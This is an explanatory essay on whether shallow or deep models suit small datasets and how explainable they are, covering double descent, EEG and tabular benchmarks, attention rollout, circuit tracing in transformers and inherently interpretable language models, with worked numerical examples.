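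Limiting a network to a single hidden layer does little to prevent memorising. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d features. For 100 patients with 20 measurements each, 220 parameters are enough. A linear model using the same measurements can fit arbitrary labels for at most 21 patients.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could produce only simple functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels. The networks' good predictions on real labels therefore can't come from a limit on what they can represent.

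Regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) explains only part of the convolutional network's ability to generalise. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised its accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so it generalised fairly well without either method.

### Preferring simple solutions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model can generalise well if training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. One example is a polynomial fitted with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 4 on x² and 1,024 on x¹⁰. The polynomial can still bend sharply, but only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

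Wilson fitted a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a regularisation penalty to simulated data from three functions, at several sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case, which undermines the rule that a small dataset requires a small model. However, the penalty suited Wilson's problems, and a researcher with data from 50 patients may not know which penalty suits their problem.

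A preference for simplicity also leads to a more useful bound. If a computer can store the trained model in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This type of generalisation bound doesn't include the number of weights, so a large network that compresses well can still have a low bound on its error. Wilson cites one that put the error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

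Small samples are still a problem. For a model of 1,000 bits trained on 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is 0.08 at 95% confidence. With 200 examples the bound is 1.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 from 200 examples, the model would have to fit into 18 bits. With so few patients, researchers can't tell from theory whether a shallow or a deep model will do better, so they have to test both.

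### Double descent

According to the classical argument, error on new data falls and then rises as a model gets more flexible. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) described a second fall after that rise and called the pattern double descent.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, produced double descent by training ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Test error peaked at the width where the network could only just fit its training data. They suggest informally that effectively only one solution fits at this width, so fitting the wrong labels distorts the network's other predictions. Wider networks have many solutions that fit, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to other predictions.

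The peak in test error moves towards larger models as the dataset grows, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. In one translation experiment, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the extra data had moved the peak to models of their size.

Modellers who use regularisation or early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect) may never see the double descent peak, which OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes as a feature of training without either. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. Double descent shows that extra parameters need not cause overfitting, but it also occurs in linear models, as Wilson points out, so it gives no special reason to prefer deep networks.

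Those experiments varied width, and increasing depth can have a different effect. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained ResNets of up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images until they fitted the training data perfectly. Making the networks wider lowered the test error, but making them deeper lowered it at first and then raised it. Both changes add parameters, so the number of parameters cannot account for the rise.

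They found the same U-shape with only 500 training images of planes and trucks, using a mathematical stand-in for infinitely wide networks. This result is better evidence for the classical worry about depth than the capacity bound is. But the error fell with depth before it rose, so the result doesn't favour very shallow networks. Other studies that stopped short of a perfect fit found that accuracy kept improving with depth.

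### Small samples of brain signals

Lee, Gitter and colleagues (2022) advise in *Ten quick tips for deep learning in biology* that deep learning can sometimes work with 100 samples per class but generally suits datasets that are orders of magnitude larger. They cite a comparison in which traditional methods matched or beat a deep network on all five clinical datasets tested. They also warn that researchers often tune the deep network carefully but leave the other methods on default settings, which would bias comparisons in the deep network's favour.

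Pretraining may change the balance, since a network that has already learned from other recordings needs less from the new ones. Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Bench*, tested this on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. They compared three pretrained deep networks (BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM) with two traditional classifiers, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and a support vector machine (SVM). The traditional classifiers used features that experts had designed, such as the signal's power in different frequency bands. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5:

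| Task | Samples | Best traditional classifier | Best pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 46 | LDA, 0.717 | LaBraM, 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 76 | SVM, 0.679 | Neuro-GPT, 0.545 |
| Mild brain injury | 177 | LDA, 0.813 | LaBraM, 0.740 |
| Parkinson's disease | 423 | LDA, 0.658 | Neuro-GPT, 0.687 |
| Epilepsy | 2,041 | SVM and LDA, 0.531 | BENDR, 0.740 |
| Abnormal recording | 2,993 | SVM, 0.722 | LaBraM, 0.838 |

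The pretrained networks clearly outperformed the traditional classifiers on the two largest of these datasets but did worse on two of the three smallest, which is roughly what the classical argument predicts.

The small differences mean little, however. Even if all 46 samples in the first row had been test samples, an accuracy of 0.74 would have a standard error of about 0.06, far more than the gap of 0.023. LaBraM's score for brain injury had a standard deviation of 0.173 across training runs, more than twice its gap from LDA. On the same task, the two traditional methods, LDA and the SVM, used the same features but differed by 0.187 in LDA's favour, which is more than the difference between LDA and LaBraM, a deep model.

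A large dataset doesn't help much if it comes from only a few people or doesn't suit the network. For recognising sleep stages, the benchmark has more than 1.3 million short segments, yet the traditional classifiers still outscored the networks by 0.671 to 0.192. The segments come from only 22 people, and Kastrati and colleagues suggest that two of the networks could not use recording channels that were absent from their pretraining data.

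*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 pretrained models and 8 specialist ones on 13 datasets. In some tests, the models had fewer than 30 labelled trials per class from the person they were meant to work for. Specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks, and larger pretrained models were not reliably better. The specialists included deep networks as well as traditional methods, so these results are evidence against assuming that pretraining or size will help, but they provide little evidence about depth.

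### Moving to a new kind of text

A model may have plenty of training data but none from the setting where people will use it. In *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling*, van der Sluis and van den Broek (2025) trained models on 50,000 Wikipedia articles to tell easy articles from difficult ones. They then tested whether the models' scores matched how hard 30 readers found 18 news articles.

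The researchers combined generalised linear models and neural networks of one to three layers with two kinds of input. The inputs were either features from research on reading, such as word length and links between sentences, or the numbers that BERT, a pretrained language model, produces for a text. The researchers count only the linear models with reading features as interpretable.

On Wikipedia, the networks beat the linear models and features from BERT beat the reading features, but both results reversed on the news articles. There, the interpretable models' predictions correlated most strongly with the readers' judgements, ahead of the best BERT-based model (0.484) and ChatGPT (0.421), which had no training for the task.

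This is good evidence that accuracy on familiar data can be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but weaker evidence in favour of shallow models. With reading features, networks with more layers also transferred better, and the two kinds of model transferred about equally well with BERT's numbers. The advantage seems to come from combining well-chosen features with a restricted way of using them. Also, with only 18 news articles, a correlation near 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.2 if the articles are independent, although testing every model on the same articles removes some of that uncertainty.

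The best interpretable models were hard to read. Linear models transferred best when they could multiply up to three features together, but these models had as many as 2,700 terms. Some weights were also misleading. The product of word length and a measure of how closely sentences relate in meaning correlated positively with difficulty in both datasets (0.22 and 0.63), but one model gave it a weight of −0.33 because other terms overlapped with it.

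### A deep network for small tables

TabPFN is the strongest counterexample to the idea that small datasets need shallow models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes it. TabPFN is a transformer, and its developers pretrained it on millions of artificial tables, each generated from a random set of relations between columns. Given a new table in which only some rows are labelled, it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Pretraining has in effect taught it which patterns are plausible in a small table, and this gives it the kind of preference Wilson describes.

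Hollmann and colleagues designed TabPFN for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. They compared it with linear models, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees, including XGBoost and CatBoost. On classification tasks, its average score with default settings was 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the others. In 2.8 seconds, it also outperformed a combination of the strongest other methods that had been tuned for four hours. The scores exaggerate the differences between methods because the researchers rescaled them so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

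Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that pretrained models such as TabPFN excel on smaller datasets, while boosted trees remain highly competitive on tabular data in general. Other researchers found that the 2025 version of TabPFN performed poorly on datasets with very many features, classes or rows. A successor, TabPFN-2.5, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features.

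TabPFN has no coefficients to read, so anyone who wants to understand its predictions has to use post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which are prone to error. A logistic regression on the same 200 rows might predict a little worse but be fully readable. Scarce data is no longer enough reason to choose the regression, and the remaining argument for it is that its predictions are easier to explain.

### Explaining a model that fits badly

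Overfitting also affects what we can learn from an explanation. Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on random labels are an extreme case. For a picture of a ship randomly labelled "frog", the local linear formula of one of the fully connected networks would show exactly how each pixel affected the network's score for "frog", but we could not learn anything about frogs from it.

Linear models can also fit noise when data are limited. Suppose researchers measure 1,000 genes in 50 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. The gene that correlates best with the disease will still typically have a correlation of about 0.45 by chance. A model built on that gene is easy to read because it has only one coefficient, but that coefficient reflects chance variation in the sample.

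Some of Sun and colleagues' credit networks overfitted, and LIME and SHAP explained them poorly. A perfect explanation method would have recovered these networks' true feature rankings, but those rankings probably partly reflected chance patterns in the training data.

A model that is too rigid misleads in a different way. Suppose a patient's risk is (x − 1)², where x is a blood reading spread evenly between 0 and 3. The best straight-line fit is x − 0.5. Its coefficient implies that each extra unit raises the risk by 1, but below 1 the risk falls as the reading rises. A doctor who trusted the coefficient might try to bring a patient's reading down from 1 to 0, which would raise the risk from its minimum of 0 to 1. More data would not help, because the best line would stay the same.

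With 10 patients, the rigid model of hospital stays predicts better than the flexible one, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the two hospitals don't differ. A shallow model that is the right choice for prediction can therefore be unsuitable for learning about the world.

Whether a faithful explanation of an overfitted model is useful depends on what people want to know. It helps a developer who is looking for faults and needs to see that the model relies on noise. A biologist who wants to learn about genes should first check that the model predicts well on patients it has not seen.

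### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A model that fits the data well may be one of many that fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Van der Sluis and van den Broek see it as a reason for optimism because one of those models may be simple, though they add that finding it can be very hard.

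The effect is a problem for explanations. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.95, and the truth is y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. After training on 50 rows, a model that uses both features has an expected squared error of about 1.04, and a model that uses only one of them has about 1.05. Fifty rows are too few to detect this difference. Yet an exact explanation of the first model divides the credit between the features, while an exact explanation of a single-feature model gives all the credit to whichever feature it uses.

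These models are all linear, so the problem occurs even without hidden layers. But a deep network can usually represent the same function as a simpler model, and many other functions too. If it predicts no better than the simpler model, using it only increases the number of explanations that fit the data.

Having more features than examples can make a linear model's coefficients less informative even when it improves predictions. Wilson explains that as the model grows beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly, the signal spreads over more weights, and the data determine each one less firmly. This can happen in double descent as test error falls for the second time.

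Researchers can measure the problem by resampling. They draw 50 rows at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, train the model again, compute the explanation again, and repeat this a few hundred times. For the model with both features, the formula for the variance of a coefficient predicts roughly what they would see:

variance of each coefficient = σ² / [n(1 − ρ²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the correlation between the features. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.95, each estimated coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a coefficient whose true value is 0.5 will often come out close to 0 or 1. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The data are enough to show that the two features matter together, but not how much each contributes, so it would be more honest to report one score for the pair.

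With 5,000 rows, the standard deviation of each coefficient falls to 0.045, and there is enough data to separate the features. No amount of data would be enough to separate x₁ and x₂ if they were identical.

Researchers should also retrain a neural network on the same data from different random starting weights. If the explanation changes as much as it does under resampling, the instability may come from training, and collecting data from more patients might not fix it.

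Resampling detects variance but not bias. The straight line fitted to the U-shaped risk would have nearly the same slope in every large sample, so its misleading coefficient would look reliable. Resampling would also miss the lung networks' reliance on misleading X-ray markers, because every resample comes from the same images.

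## Explaining transformers of one layer and of many

A hospital with records of 50 patients can always try a logistic regression, but the systems that write or translate text well are deep transformers, so advice to choose a shallow model is of little use for those tasks. Researchers can still test the reasoning behind the advice by building transformers with one or two layers and seeing what becomes harder to explain as they add more.

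A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. Every layer then updates the vector at each position in two stages. First, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from the positions it can draw on. Then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both stages have skip connections, so they add their results to the existing vector. In a language model, a final matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for every token that might come next.

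### One layer as an exact sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They also left out biases and normalisation. Without any layers, such a model can predict the next token only from the present one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". A layer of attention adds one term per head. If the attention weights are held fixed, the score for a possible next token y is

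score(y) = D(present token, y) + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ × Eₕ(token j, y)

D is the direct path, which bypasses the attention layer. The number aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j, and Eₕ is a table of how much each token raises or lowers the score of y when head h copies that token.

Suppose a text ends with "keep it in" and y is "mind". The direct path from "in" adds 0.5 to the score for "mind". One head gives "keep" a weight of 0.8, and its table has a value of 3 for the effect of "keep" on "mind", so it adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If everything else adds nothing, the score is 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9, and this sum explains it exactly, without a surrogate.

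In a one-layer model, people can also work out where the attention weights come from. Apart from the effect of position, each head computes them from a second table, which scores every pairing of the current token with an earlier one. Together, the two tables list patterns such as "keep … in mind". They also reveal mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table covers all three words at once.

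However, the tables are enormous, each with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are too many numbers for anyone to keep in mind. They could still summarise part of one model because 10 of its 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens.

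### The number of paths

Each term in the sum is a path from a token to the output. With 12 heads per layer, a one-layer model has 13 paths, one direct and one through each head. A second layer lets every path either bypass that layer or pass through one of 12 more heads, for 13² = 169 paths in total. Of these, one is direct, 24 pass through a single head and 144 pass through two. Twelve layers give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³ paths, which would take a person about 740,000 years to read at one path per second.

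The sum stays exact at any depth as long as the attention weights are fixed, so the difficulty is its length. That may be less of a problem than it seems, because many paths may contribute almost nothing. When Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of all the paths that pass through a head in each layer of a small two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. If the same held for 12 layers, 145 paths would account for most of the model's performance. But they suspect that longer paths matter much more in larger models.

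The count also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their units are nonlinear, so fixing the attention weights is not enough to turn them into a sum of paths.

### What a second layer can do

Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The obvious next word is "Sally", and a two-layer transformer can find it as follows:

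1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Sally" now holds a record that "Aunt" came before it.
2. A head in the second layer, working at the final "Aunt", gives most of its weight to positions whose record matches the present token. That leads it to "Sally".
3. The same head raises the score of the token at that position.

Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. In their two-layer model, induction heads could continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

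A single layer cannot do this efficiently, because its attention to "Sally" depends on "Sally" and the present token, not on the word before "Sally". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the same task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough when the model has to match any larger number of preceding tokens.

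This is a serious problem for the advice to prefer shallow models. A one-layer substitute for an induction head might be too large for anyone to read, while the two-layer mechanism takes only three steps to describe. Similarly, layered rules can express parity more briefly than a flat list.

The second layer makes the explanation harder to find. The induction head's attention weights correctly point to "Sally", but they don't show why. The reason lies in the first layer, where the important head appears to only attend to the previous word. Holding the attention weights fixed would hide this connection, because the first-layer head affects the answer by changing the induction head's attention.

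### Attention weights in higher layers

Many people use attention weights as an explanation, assuming that a word with a large weight influenced the model's output. In the first layer, each weight at least refers to one token, but in later layers it refers to a position whose vector mixes information from many tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a 12-layer version of BERT. They used gradients to estimate how much of each position's vector came from the token originally there. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one in 30% of cases. Even so, a linear map could recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. A position's vector can therefore still identify its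 original token when most of its content comes from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues also found a problem that doesn't depend on depth. Each BERT head works with vectors of only 64 numbers. If a text has more than about 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a head exactly the same output. In the one-layer sum, a different set could credit different tokens without changing the score. The model computes one particular set, but part of that set has no effect on the answer.

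Attention rollout tries to correct for mixing by tracing attention back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it. For each layer, the method averages the attention weights over the heads, then averages the result with an identity matrix, which represents the part of the signal that bypasses attention:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies the matrices from all the layers. Suppose a text has two tokens, X and Y. After the first layer, position 1 is 60% X and 40% Y, and position 2 is 20% X and 80% Y. In the second layer, position 1 takes 60% from itself and 40% from position 2. X's share of position 1 is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, and Y's is 0.56. Position 1's raw attention weights in the second layer were 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2, which would have exaggerated the importance of Y.

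Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. They also tried a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word. These are the average rank correlations:

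| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention worked well in the first layer but was almost useless in the next three. Rollout fixed most of this problem, but its best result was barely better than reading the first layer's weights. On a model that classified the sentiment of reviews, none of the three methods had a correlation with the gradients above 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that explanations contain more sign errors as layers are added to attention models, which also suggests that depth makes attention less reliable.

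### What rollout leaves out

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps only attention and the connections that bypass it, so rollout is in effect a surrogate. *LIG* (2026) points out that rollout ignores the feed-forward networks and the size of the vectors that attention moves. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.9 but copies a vector close to zero, the token has almost no effect, yet rollout gives it most of the credit.

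Depth causes a further problem, because attention rollout can give practically the same explanation for every position in a deep model. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained small transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and similar features. Each row of the rollout matrix shows how much one position draws on each feature. The largest difference between any two rows, on a scale from 0 (identical rows) to 1, was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20.

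Accuracy was about the same at every depth, so it cannot explain the change. The cause is probably the repeated multiplication of non-negative matrices, which also makes some LRP heatmaps stop depending on the class. This is a fault in the explanation method. The network's vectors may not have become alike, because rollout omits much of what keeps them different. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of attention, not as a faithful explanation of the predictions. Rollout's ranking of all the features had almost no correlation with the ranking from an approximation to SHAP, although the two methods often agreed on several of the top six.

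Rollout has similar trouble with language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied it to six of them, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Rollout gave most of the credit to a few unimportant tokens, and its results for different sentences were hard to tell apart. This may be partly because many language models can attend only to earlier tokens, which biases rollout towards the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema had warned about this bias and recommended correcting for it.

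### Circuit tracing

Newer methods try to include the computations that rollout omits. One of the best known is circuit tracing, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the feed-forward networks, whose individual units often respond to many unrelated concepts, with a larger set of units called features. The method has four main steps:

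1. Train a substitute that reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward networks from features, with only around a hundred features active for each token. People can label many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them, such as texts about Copenhagen.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed.
3. Compare the substitute's outputs with the original ones, and add the differences back in as "error nodes".
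4. Draw a graph of how the features affect one another and the answer, and remove the parts with little influence.

After the third step, the adjusted model gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt. Adding back the errors would make even a useless substitute match, so the match doesn't show that the substitute is good. Its value depends on how much of the answer comes from features and how much from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

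Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute with 10 million features for an 18-layer model. Without the error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They measured this only on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text. The substitute's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

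### How the errors build up

A graph for a sentence ending in "telephone" illustrates how much the errors accumulate. Features accounted for about 80% of the input to the most important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to words in the prompt, and the other 39% came from error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues also trained a separate substitute for each layer. On the same sentence, features accounted for 78% of the input, almost as much as in the main version, but only 37% of the influence traced back to the prompt. The main version does better because its features can affect every later layer directly, which shortens the paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the main version and 3.7 with separate substitutes. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% is left after 2.3 steps. If 78% survives each step, about 40% is left after 3.7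 steps. These estimates are close to the reported 61% and 37%, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

Shorter paths may also misrepresent the model. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate substitutes produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the main version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but some of the Copenhagen features in the chain also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the simpler graph leaves out part of how it reached its answer.

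A more direct test was to make the same change inside the original model and the adjusted substitute, then compare the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Over the following layers, the directions diverged considerably and the sizes diverged even more. This supports the idea that explanation errors grow with depth, because the measurements come from the same model and differ only in the number of layers between the change and its effect.

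The graphs still contain useful information. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to check with such experiments.

The method also holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to a particular word. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the important clue was the word "Aunt" before it. The 2021 analysis of two-layer models did explain this. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose answer B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

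Research in 2026 has addressed parts of the problem. *LIG* applies Integrated Gradients within each layer to separate the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for a subnetwork of a chosen size that approximates the full model's output. This search can narrow down which components to study, but people still have to work out what those components compute.

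### Making language models easier to read

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers set most of the weights to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. Reducing the inputs to every unit from 1,000 to four, for example, reduces the number of paths leading back from a unit through two layers from a million to 16. The researchers found small, readable circuits for several simple tasks. However, the sparser models were less capable, and the researchers still had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

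Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, worked at a much larger scale, with a model of about 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. Just before the final matrix, they inserted a module that expresses the model's vector as a sum of concepts people can understand, plus a remainder. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

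The final matrix is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the remainder. If a concept for medicine adds 2, one for formal writing adds 0.5 and the remainder adds 1, the score is 3.5. People can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. B-cos networks give a similar exact sum for images, but over pixels rather than concepts.

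Steerling-8B has another advantage for finding out which words in a prompt mattered. Tests that remove words usually give a model abnormal input, which makes them less reliable. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so text with missing words is normal input for it.

The concept module seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concepts, because the amount of training differs too. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as scale increased. The larger models also predicted the concepts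 more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a more capable model must be harder to understand, but the exact sum explains only the last step. The module contains about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary deep transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present. A reader can see that the medicine concept added 2 to the score, but not how the layers below detected that the text was about medicine.
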